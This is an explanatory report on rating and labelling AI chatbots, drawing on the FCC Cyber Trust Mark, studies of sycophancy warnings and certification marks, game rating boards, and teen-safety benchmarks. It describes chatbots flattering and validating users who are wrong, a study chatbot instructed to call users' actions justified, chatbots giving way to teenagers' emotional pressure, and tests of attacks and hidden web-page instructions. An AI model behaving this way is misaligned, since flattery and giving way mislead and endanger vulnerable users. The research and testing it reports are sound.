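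The United States has been trying to introduce its own security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, since July 2023, but it has not yet reached shoppers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the voluntary programme, while other organisations will issue the labels, and one of them leads the work on standards and tests. The label will combine a mark showing that a product has passed with a QR code linking to a public register, which gives details about each product's security (FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things*, 2024).

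UL Solutions, the company behind the UL mark, was the first leader of the Cyber Trust Mark programme. It withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman had raised concerns about its ties to China. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as its replacement in April 2026. In October the FCC asked for public comments on the label's design, on checks after sale and on what to do when an organisation that issues labels pulls out (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes to see labelled products in 2027. The security requirements and test methods are still unsettled.

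The FCC also proposes that manufacturers renew their certification every three years. It is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to children, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Three years may be reasonable for a doorbell, but a three-year certificate issued in ChatGPT's first month would have stayed valid while the company replaced the underlying model several times.

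Companies may be slow to apply for a mark. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, advises manufacturers to weigh any retail advantage against the risk of making public claims about security. The FCC decided against giving certified companies a safe harbor, so a customer whose camera is hacked can still sue. The children's privacy programmes did offer legal protection, and companies joined for it even when the checks were poor. Without that protection, a careful company might decide that a mark isn't worth the risk. Chatbot makers have more reason to hesitate, since the states suing OpenAI have already cited its app's age ratings against it.

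## What have experiments with labels on AI systems found?

A warning can make people trust a chatbot less without making them more likely to resist its flattery. Certification marks often raise people's stated trust in an AI system, but there is little evidence so far that they change how people use it. Most of the experiments are recent, and nearly all took place on a screen, with invented products or a single short conversation.

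### A warning above the chat

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Some lawmakers want chatbots to carry a warning about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 adults in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, and published their analysis plan beforehand. Each participant had been through a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as one over excluding someone or interfering in another person's business, and discussed it with a chatbot, which gave eight replies. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest any action on the dispute unless the user asked.

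About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- **Basic:** the chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Sycophancy:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Impact:** the same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards the participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows how each banner changed the average answer compared with no banner. The changes are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers varied.

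| What participants rated | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear change | –0.18 | –0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | –0.11 | –0.11 |
| Its objectivity | no clear change | –0.11 | –0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | –0.15 | –0.11 |
| Being in the right | –0.05 | –0.08 | –0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | –0.01 |

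Even the largest of these effects is small. If you picked at random one person who had seen the sycophancy banner and one who had seen no banner, the second would trust the chatbot's morals more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. The figures in the last two rows could all be due to chance. People who saw the stronger banners thought somewhat less of the chatbot, but they felt about as understood, cared for and sure of themselves as everyone else.

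The paper's title is a little too definite, though. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 wouldn't matter. The impact banner could plausibly have changed people's belief that they were right by anything from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a small but worthwhile benefit is still possible. The banner increased people's willingness to repair the conflict by at most about 0.09, which is below the 0.15 threshold.

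All the participants talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much harm the flattery did. An earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to one that wasn't. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person less often. This may partly explain why the banners failed, since users who know that a chatbot is flattering them still haven't heard the other person's side of the argument.

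Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not reduce that feeling. People may also readily accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they do.

PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes a computer simulation of users who weighed every piece of evidence correctly. A chatbot that always agreed with them still led half of them into false beliefs, and warning the users did not solve the problem. A chatbot can mislead by mentioning only the facts that suit the user, and a user who knows this still can't tell what is missing.

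### A warning that did change minds

In a study of political conversations, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were. They then gave each person a chatbot that agreed with them, disagreed with them or had no special instructions. The sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Marvel and Ju (2026) tried to prevent this kind of overconfidence with warning labels, but Ibrahim and colleagues report that the labels did not reduce it.

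Labels that only name the author seem to have little effect. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read messages about policies such as importing medicines, and randomly varied whether a label attributed them to AI or to a human expert. The AI label didn't stop the messages from persuading people, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*.

But a more pointed warning did make an AI less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version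 of this warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22% with one. A vaguer note about biases that AI companies try to correct had significantly less effect than the warnings about the opposing party.

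People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more because they expected the chatbot to oppose them. A warning about sycophancy leads people to expect a chatbot that is too much on their side, so they would probably feel less like arguing with it.

The warning was effective, but if the economists are right, it did harm by leading more people to keep a false belief. The same could happen with useful advice. The chatbot tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices more accurate on average when there was a right answer. People would lose that help if a label put them off chatbots in general. So a fall in trust isn't enough to show that a warning has succeeded.

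### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

The basic banner had no measurable effect on any outcome in the sycophancy experiment. Reminders like this are still popular with lawmakers, and WUWM (2026) reports that New York and California are asking companies to add them.

In a February 2026 journal article, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that rules requiring chatbots to remind users they are not talking to a human may be ineffective or even harmful. People who seek out a chatbot for company already know what it is, so a reminder is unlikely to protect them much, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

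A reminder could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else may feel lonelier each time she reads that it isn't a person. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a desire to join the chatbot in its reality. The article is an opinion piece, and a single case can't establish what reminders do. The basic banner did no obvious harm in the sycophancy experiment, but participants were discussing a quarrel, and the researchers didn't measure distress.

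The risk probably depends on the subject of conversation. The two researchers say in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* that reminders may be less harmful when the conversation is less emotional. A notice that appears every few hours does so however emotional the conversation is. According to Michigan State University (2026), the researchers want studies of when to send or withhold a reminder, how to word it, and how it affects emotional dependence.

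Age may also matter. Ambrose points out that young children can confuse fictional experiences with real ones, so a seven-year-old might benefit from a reminder that would only upset a lonely teenager.

### The case against relying on warnings

In her August 2026 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose argues that mandatory warning labels show concern without giving meaningful protection. She writes that most users ignore them and children don't always understand them. She expects people to dismiss chatbot warnings without reading them, as they do with cookie notices on websites, and companies to treat the warnings as a formality.

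The sycophancy experiment supports her conclusion better than her reasoning. People evidently read the stronger banners, because they trusted the chatbot less, but the banners didn't clearly protect their judgement. People also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. The researchers measured only this stated intention, but if people did use it less, a warning could do some good by keeping them away from a flattering chatbot.

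Elsewhere in the paper, Ambrose rejects comparisons between chatbots and cigarettes because cigarettes of every brand contain the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another. This is a good argument for rating chatbots individually rather than putting an identical warning on all of them.

Both Ambrose and Ibrahim's team doubt that warnings protect people, but they disagree about what to do instead. Ibrahim's team wants to improve the models, for instance by having them present several points of view or ask questions before taking the user's side. Ambrose tells lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". She considers "sycophancy" too vague a term for a law and would let parents limit flattery through a chatbot's settings.

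She also cites a study in *Science* which found that people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. This appears to be the published version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which found that such models made people less willing to repair their conflicts. People's preference for sycophantic models is therefore weak evidence that the models are good for them.

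Besides parental controls, Ambrose favours lessons in using AI and a "child flag", which a parent would switch on once on a child's phone or computer. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. This would work without anyone reading a label, but somebody would still have to decide which chatbots or conversations to restrict. She does support some labels. She wants chatbots to disclose paid content, and suggests that the industry develop shared standards for "emotional dependency disclosures".

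### Do certification marks make people trust AI?

A good certification mark should raise trust in the systems that deserve it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used an existing Swiss mark for digital services. Auditors award the mark after checking 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and the fair treatment of users.

The researchers asked 302 Swiss adults to imagine one AI system making an important decision, such as diagnosing an illness or judging a job application, and another doing something minor, such as recommending music. Participants rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the mark, and then rated the same systems again as if they had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the important decisions and from 67 to 73 for the minor tasks. Trust in certified systems for important decisions therefore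 remained lower than trust in uncertified systems for minor tasks.

No comparison group gave ratings twice without reading about a mark. Some participants probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and adding nine points to an imaginary system's rating had no consequences for them. Shoppers responded far less to food labels in French supermarkets than in the laboratory, and the same could happen with marks on AI systems.

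The researchers also interviewed 12 people about what the mark meant to them. Eleven thought its security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two thought the same of "fair user interaction". One wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the mark didn't show. Some feared that a mark without such figures could lead to blind trust.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with separate groups, which is a better design. In the largest, with 846 people, mostly in Britain, a mark raised trust in an invented system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, a mark that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

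But in the largest experiment, people who saw a system without a mark also read that it "has not received a certification label", just after learning that other systems had. Some of the difference between responses to marked and unmarked systems may therefore come from suspicion of the unmarked one. An app store is unlikely to point out that a mark is missing, and when Google hid companies' names in the Chrome browser, most people carried on as usual.

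The same experiment found that seeing a certified system lowered people's trust in an uncertified one. If this happened in real shops, it would give companies a strong reason to seek certification. It would also penalise a small company that had a safe product but couldn't afford an audit.

Not every experiment finds an effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust marks generally made no difference, though they did increase trust among people who trusted the organisation issuing them. A new organisation for rating chatbots would have to earn that trust first. Participants most wanted a verification mark, even though they understood that kind least.

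### Trust and money

Formal verification means mathematically proving that a system will behave in a specified way whatever the user enters. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a proof, or an ordinary certificate, would affect what people did as well as what they said. They asked 520 people, recruited through a German-language panel, to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. Most had an AI adviser called FinBot. Of these, some learned nothing about its quality, some read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection company, had certified it, and some read that methods used by mathematicians had proved it reliable. The remaining participants had a certified human adviser.

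| Adviser | Average trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information on quality | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust. There was also no statistically significant difference in investment, although the paper's subtitle raises the possibility that verification is "decisive for investment behavior" and the median investment was much higher with verification. Individual sums varied so widely that chance alone would, more than half the time, produce differences in the averages at least as large as those observed. A second test, better suited to such uneven data, also found no significant difference.

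People who trusted FinBot more also invested more, but trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amounts. Most studies of AI certification measure only trust, so they are a poor guide to how people would act.

The descriptions may have weakened the marks' effect. Participants who saw the certified FinBot also read that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Few real marks come with such a frank explanation, and a mark whose limits are explained may be less persuasive. The money was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing if they chose badly.

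The investment's result did change people's trust. Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was far higher in the first group, by 1.25 standard deviations, although everyone had read that market conditions were partly responsible.

### Energy labels for AI models

Professionals choosing between AI models may find labels more useful. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them labels summarising the performance and energy use of two image-recognition models. The labels were modelled on the European energy label, and one interviewee compared the experience to looking for a washing machine at the store.

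The interviewees generally liked the labels' simplicity. They thought the labels would help them narrow down their options and explain their choice to colleagues who weren't experts, and some began to pay more attention to energy use. Others misunderstood parts of the labels. The interviewees disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify their own models. All 16 had volunteered, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most. Their task was also easier than a parent's, because an image-recognition model does one job and its mistakes are easy to count.

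### The experiments still to run

None of these experiments tested a label on children, or on parents choosing a chatbot for a child. An experiment with parents would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show them an app store page with several chatbots, randomly vary the age rating on each, and give them a subscription to the one they choose, so that the choice has consequences.

Repeated use is harder to study. Participants in the sycophancy experiment saw a banner during one short conversation, but a teenager might see it several times a day for months and could either stop noticing it or gradually absorb its message. The effects of flattery may also build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports changes over time in how people experience the company of other humans, so a trial that ends after eight replies could miss much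 of the harm and any benefit of a warning.

The labels in these experiments were also not enforced. Participants could ignore a warning and carry on, whereas age ratings on games became effective when shops started refusing to sell to underage buyers. A phone maker could test the effect of enforcement by randomly giving some families parental controls that block chatbots rated above their child's age, showing other families only the rating, and comparing which chatbots the children in each group used.

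## What would a chatbot's rating be a rating of?

Film boards rate finished films. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), American raters must see the completed film before rating it, and the rating covers only that version. The board may keep a copy to check later that cinemas are showing the film it rated. Because the film is finished, raters can count the swear words. One use of the harsher sexual ones normally means at least a PG-13, and two normally mean an R.

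This method is already hard to apply fully to games, because raters can't follow every route through a long one. They rely on the publisher to show them the most extreme content, which works because the publisher made the content and knows where it is. If a later download has more extreme content than the original game, the ESRB requires the publisher to submit that too.

A chatbot company can't send raters a video of the worst thing its chatbot will say, because the chatbot writes its replies during conversations. Games studios now face the same difficulty with characters whose lines an AI model writes during play. The law firm Fenwick tells studios in *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026) that the legal question is shifting from what a character said to whether the studio built reasonable safeguards. A chatbot's rating would likewise have to measure something other than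 finished content, and a parent would learn something different from each possible measure.

### Ratings for content nobody has seen

Rating boards have some experience with content they can't examine. According to ESRB's history, it introduced a warning in 1997 about material made by users of online games and websites. On games, the notice later read "Online Interactions Not Rated by the ESRB". Patricia Vance, the board's president, explains that a rating can't reflect how other players behave or what they create. Since 2012 ESRB has also listed "interactive elements" for downloaded games and apps, such as "Users Interact" and "Unrestricted Internet". ESRB's *Ratings Guide* says these don't influence the age rating.

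PEGI has a parental-guidance icon for apps that act as portals, such as streaming services. Google, whose app store displays the icon, explains that what a user selects in such an app may not be appropriate for a child. ESRB's equivalent is the phrase "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised". *What Parents Need To Know About Roblox* (Vance, 2025) gives the example of Disney+, which offers both *Bluey*, a cartoon for small children, and *Logan*, an R-rated film. The service as a whole is rated T, for ages 13 and up.

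Such notices are accurate and easy to issue, but a parent learns little from them beyond the need to be careful. On a game, the notice exempts one part of the product and the rating still covers the rest. If a board exempted a chatbot's replies, it would have almost nothing left to rate except the menus.

The portal icon fits chatbots better, since what a chatbot produces also depends on what the user asks for. But a streaming service can hide *Logan* from a child's account because the film has its own rating, whereas nobody can rate a chatbot's reply before it exists. The nearest equivalent would be an automatic filter that checks each reply before the child sees it, and the rating would then apply to the filter.

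Germany's games board, the USK, has done more than add a notice. GamesMarket reports that it reviewed nearly 20 platforms on which users make games for one another, looking at both the available games and the parental controls, and raised the age ratings of half of them. Roblox went from 12 to 16 because of violence, content meant for different age groups, and stronger pressure to buy things. (In America it was still rated T, for Teen, in August 2025.) So a board can give an age rating to a product it can't review in full, if it is willing to check samples and revise the rating.

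### The average conversation

The most obvious thing to measure is how a chatbot usually behaves. Average harm is the chance that a randomly chosen one of a group's real conversations went badly. To calculate it, a rater would sort the conversations by subject, multiply each subject's share by the rate at which those conversations go badly, and add up the results. Apple uses a much rougher version of this idea when it asks developers how often certain kinds of content appear in their apps.

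Suppose that 1% of teenagers' conversations with a chatbot concern self-harm, and that 5% of those go badly. That adds 0.05% (1% × 5%) to the average rate of harm, or five conversations in every 10,000. If nothing else went wrong, the company could truthfully advertise that 99.95% of its conversations with teenagers go well.

But all the harm falls on the teenagers who bring up self-harm, and their risk is one in 20 each time. If the chances were independent, a boy who brought it up in 20 separate conversations would have a 64% chance of at least one bad conversation. The 0.05% figure is too low for him and too high for a girl who only wants help with her French, who would face no risk.

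The same reply can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected replies from three leading models to general questions about health and money, and had another AI model rate their safety from 1 to 7. When the rating model was given no information about the user, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". When it was also given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, who might be poor, chronically ill and isolated, the same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

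The researchers then added some of those personal details to the questions, but this didn't fully close the gap. No panel of human experts checked the judge's scores, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction, which was the same for all three models and both subjects.

Average harm is still useful to parents of ordinary children, who reasonably want to know how often the product goes wrong for children like theirs. But a rater would need to define "children like theirs" quite narrowly and know what those children talk about with the chatbot. Usually only the company has records of those conversations.

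### How two chatbots can swap places

Chatbots A and B are invented examples. With A, 5% of conversations about self-harm go badly, but only 0.1% of all others do, usually because of a crude joke. With B, the figures are 1% and 0.3%. A is better than B at resisting deliberate attempts to get instructions for self-harm, but a patient enough user can get them from either.

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Safer |
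|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm, if 1% of conversations concern self-harm | 0.15% | 0.31% | A |
| Average harm, if 10% do | 0.59% | 0.37% | B |
| Conversations about self-harm only | 5% | 1% | B |
| Attempts needed to get instructions for self-harm | 30 | 5 | A |
| Worst reply anyone can get | Instructions | Instructions | Neither |

B overtakes A on average harm once about 5% of the group's conversations concern self-harm. So A could deserve the better grade for schoolchildren in general, and B for children seeing a counsellor. The first row also gives a crude joke the same weight as a mishandled conversation about self-harm. Testing can't settle how much weight each should get, because that is a moral judgement. If a rater decided that one mishandled conversation was as bad as five crude jokes, B would come out very slightly ahead in that row too.

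Real models can also rank differently in one category than they do overall. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) scored 12 models on child safety in ten categories, including self-harm, health and family. When the questions gave no hint of the user's age, GPT 5 Mini scored 3.78 on aggression and Llama 3.3-70B scored 2.96. But GPT 5 Mini's overall score was lower, at 3.06 against 3.14. Qwen 3.6-27B also scored 3.14 overall, but it scored much higher than Llama on aggression and school, and lower on family and moral questions. A label that rounded the overall scores to one decimal place would give all three models 3.1.

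The choice of test matters too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several combinations of test and scoring method. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but those in the middle moved around, one by nine places. If the same is true of chatbots, a label could identify the very good and very bad ones fairly reliably, but the difference between a B and a C might mean nothing.

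*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found even less agreement among safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk. It compared how four tests ranked 12 models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, the tests scored 0.10, which chance alone could easily produce. They measured different dangers, such as helping with a crime and obeying instructions hidden in a web page, so they could disagree without any of them being a bad test. A single grade for "safety" would therefore depend heavily on which danger the rater chose.

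Averages across subjects have the same weakness. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean safety score of 73.2%, but no model was among the best in all ten areas tested. The models scored relatively well on misinformation and malicious requests, and worse on privacy and unqualified professional advice. A parent is more likely to care about bad medical advice than about whether the chatbot will help a criminal.

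### One use at a time

A rating could instead cover a single use, such as emotional support. That would suit the many parents who are happy for a chatbot to help with homework but don't want their child confiding in it.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this kind so far. Twelve clinicians helped write 106 scenarios in which a 13- to 17-year-old turns to a chatbot, along with 22 criteria for a safe response. An AI model played the teenager, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 of these conversations, and another model judged the results.

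The criteria cover help a chatbot should have given as well as harm it shouldn't have done. For example, it should notice a teenager's indirect hint of suicidal thoughts, ask whether they are safe, and help them find a trusted adult. Many tests count a refusal as safe, but *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, points out that a refusal may leave a child worse off. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a child mentioned feeling sad could get a perfect score on a test that checked only for harmful sentences.

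A grade for emotional support would be much more informative than one for the whole product, but a parent may have trouble acting on it. A child's conversation about homework can turn to loneliness within the same app. Unless the chatbot has a setting that limits conversations about feelings, a parent who sees a good grade for homework and a bad one for emotional support has to allow both uses or neither.

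### A version for teenagers

Some companies already make separate versions for younger users, and a rating could apply to only one version. Mock and colleagues tested something close to this by running each conversation with and without an instruction that gave the teenager's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

| Share of criteria failed | Without the instruction | With it |
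|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The teenage version cut failures by over 40% overall, mostly where a chatbot only had to stop doing something. It didn't get better at noticing what a teenager was hinting at. A parent who learned the overall figure would probably assume that it handled suicide better too.

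The clinicians chose difficult situations on purpose, and one conversation can fail several criteria, so these percentages don't mean that a quarter of teenagers' real conversations go wrong. The researchers also tested the chatbots through the APIs that software developers use, and a finished app with its own filters might do better or worse.

An age-specific rating is the closest thing to the age on a film poster, and parents would understand it immediately. But *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that parents want different things from a chatbot depending on their child's stage of development, and suggested that chatbots adjust their content, tone and reading level to match. One version for everyone from 13 to 17 can't do that very precisely. The rating would also be useless for a child whom the company had mistaken for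 an adult, or who used the chatbot without logging in.

### The worst reply, and the effort it takes

A film's strongest scene often decides its rating, which is fair because everyone who watches the film will see that scene. But a chatbot's worst reply might appear once in ten million conversations, after a user has spent an evening trying to provoke it. If raters judged chatbots by the worst reply anyone could obtain, every general-purpose chatbot would probably be rated 18, and the label wouldn't help people choose between them.

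Rating the effort needed to get the reply is more useful. American rules for child-resistant medicine bottles work this way. Testers give the bottle to children under five, and it passes if at least 80% of them can't open it within ten minutes. Older adults also have to be able to open it, so a maker can't pass with a bottle that nobody can open. A similar test for chatbots could record how many attempts a 13-year-old needs to get instructions for self-harm, and check that the chatbot still answers reasonable questions about health.

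Safety researchers already compare how models behave under ordinary conditions and under deliberate attack. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) did this for 22 models and found that attacks succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash Preview than against the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash. So companies can make harmful replies harder to obtain, even if they can't rule them out.

It may take only emotional pressure, though, which most teenagers know how to apply. In some of the SAFE-Teen conversations, the chatbot set a limit, for instance by refusing to give advice about medication. The researchers then continued copies of the conversation in different ways. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another she used emotional pressure to keep asking. Without the special instruction, this pressure raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage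 points, and more than 80% of the chatbots did worse.

For a parent, effort separates what a child might find by accident from what they would have to look for. It is a good measure for a curious or defiant child, but a poor one for a child in distress, who isn't trying to get around the safeguards and whom a chatbot may fail just by missing a hint.

### Rating the features

A rater could avoid much of this uncertainty by looking at how the product is built. Does the chatbot remember earlier conversations? Does it offer romantic role-play? Does it send messages asking the user to come back? An examiner can often answer such questions in an afternoon, and the answers change less often than the replies do. (Romantic role-play is only partly a feature, since a chatbot without a romantic mode may still play along if a user starts it.)

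Europe's games board has just moved in this direction. Since June 2026, PEGI has set minimum ages for certain features of new games, whatever the games show on screen. The main ones, according to PC Gamer's *Europe's game rating agency takes aim at in-app purchases, loot boxes* and the law firm Bird & Bird, are:

| Feature | Minimum age |
|---|---|
| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 |
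| Loss of content or progress for staying away | 12 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes | 16 |
| Tradable cryptocurrency items that the player needs | 18 |
| Chat with no way to block or report anyone | 18 |

The football series EA Sports FC, long rated suitable for ages 3 and up, was likely to be rated 16 because it sells random packs of player cards. Kotaku reports that the rating of *Pokémon Pokopia* rose from 3 to 7 because the game encourages players to return.

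Some of these rules would easily apply to companion chatbots. A character's small reward for a returning user resembles a daily quest. If the character sulks or becomes less affectionate because the user has been away, that is closer to the kind of punishment PEGI considers unsuitable for children under 12.

The evidence behind the age limits is weaker than their precision suggests. Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026) records that PEGI settled on 16 for loot boxes even though academics had told the board there was no hard evidence of harm. Chatbot raters would be in the same position, since Virginia's technology commission found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm. It may still be sensible to set a limit before there is strong evidence, but the label should then not present the limit as a measurement.

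In October 2026, PEGI also began reclassifying some games that were already on sale. All games with loot boxes, new or old, will move to a 16 rating. PEGI can't do the same for games that press players to return, because no database records which ones do.

### What happened in Germany

Germany tried this first. A 2021 law extended the country's youth protection rules to cover risks such as chats, spending and gambling-like mechanisms, and the USK has considered them in its age ratings since January 2023. In most cases it prints a short description of the feature beside the age. It raises the age only if its examiners find a significant risk, and it also takes into account protective measures such as parental controls.

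In 2024 the USK carried out 1,515 classifications and found such features in nearly 30% of the games, according to GamesMarket. About a third of those games got a higher age rating as a result, the law firm Reed Smith reports. That is roughly one game in ten. (A magazine article by Steininger gives the figure as a third of all games, apparently by mistake.)

The system was also supposed to change the games. If a publisher turned spending off by default, so that a parent had to switch it on, the game could get a lower age rating. In two years, only one game did so. Evidently most publishers would rather accept a higher age rating than lose sales to children whose parents never open the settings. A chatbot company might make the same choice about memory or messages that invite users back, unless the higher rating drove users away.

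### Should features change the age?

ESRB has no plans to follow PEGI. A spokesperson told PC Gamer that ESRB's research shows parents want to know about spending and online communication, but "it could be confusing if non-content related features influence Rating Category assignments". ESRB prefers to list these features separately and let parents use the controls on the device.

The objection is reasonable. Under PEGI's rules, a game can be rated 16 for realistic violence or for a packet of football cards, and a parent who doesn't mind one may strongly object to the other. PEGI's director, Dirk Bosmans, accepts that there is a problem. He asked, "If we add this, are parents losing information?" and called the change a difficult exercise.

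But many parents never read the descriptions, and parental controls often don't use them either. On Google's app store, a parent can block everything above a chosen age, but the age rating doesn't take interactive features into account. An app rated 12 with a note about romantic role-play would therefore pass a filter set to 12, and the note would help only parents who look for it.

PEGI can also argue that it is answering the questions parents ask most, which are how long their child plays, with whom, and whether the child is spending money (PEGI, 2026). None of these is about blood or swearing. Parents of children who use chatbots probably have similar worries, and they would learn more from a chatbot's features than from a count of its rude words.

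The German compromise looks better than either extreme, as the poker-based card game *Balatro* shows. PEGI initially rated it 18 because of its gambling theme, while the USK rated it 12 and added a note. For chatbots, a board could describe memory in a note and raise the age rating for sexual role-play. It would still have to decide hard cases, such as a companion that declares its love for the user but never says anything explicit.

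### Rating the company

The last possibility is to certify how the company works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI systems. To be certified, a company must show an auditor, for example, that it has assigned responsibility for risks, assesses how its systems could affect people, and finds and corrects its own mistakes. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of bad replies or a minimum age for users.

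ESRB already bases some app ratings on a company's rules. Under its criteria for non-game apps, social media apps generally get a T if their guidelines ban nudity and graphic violence (with an exception for news), and an M if they allow them. Rating the guidelines is quick, and the rating doesn't go out of date with every new post. But a ban in the guidelines doesn't guarantee that the company will enforce it. A chatbot company could easily publish a rule that its product must never encourage self-harm, and most would say they already have one.

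A certificate for management goes further than that, because an auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures. A test result may be obsolete a month after a new model replaces the old one, but a certified procedure for testing every new model before release should still apply. Such a certificate is valuable to a school or health service choosing a supplier, especially if it can ask to see what the auditor examined.

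A parent in an app store would see only the mark, and would probably assume that somebody had talked to the chatbot and found it safe for her child. Shoppers similarly took TRUSTe's privacy seal as a sign that a business was honest in general. But two companies could hold the same certificate even if one sold a homework helper and the other a romantic companion for adults.

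## How could a chatbot be tested well enough to be rated?

To give a chatbot any kind of rating, somebody has to talk to it and judge its replies. Common Sense Media has been doing this since 2023. Its grades have changed a good deal because both the chatbots and the tests have changed.

### From a test account to a grade

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the method:

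1. Researchers ask the company for information about the product, and carry on whether or not it replies.
2. They write a test plan for that product, drawing on expert advice, existing sets of test questions and examples of real conversations between children.
3. Where they can, they open accounts set to a child's or teenager's age, with the protections for that age switched on. They then talk to the chatbot in character as a curious, vulnerable or provocative teenager. They often repeat a prompt, because the chatbot may answer it differently next time.
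4. Staff and outside specialists review the replies and rate the product on eight principles, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and handling data responsibly.
5. They give it an overall risk level: Minimal, Low, Moderate, High or Unacceptable.
6. The company sees the findings before publication. It can point out factual mistakes but has no say over the grade.

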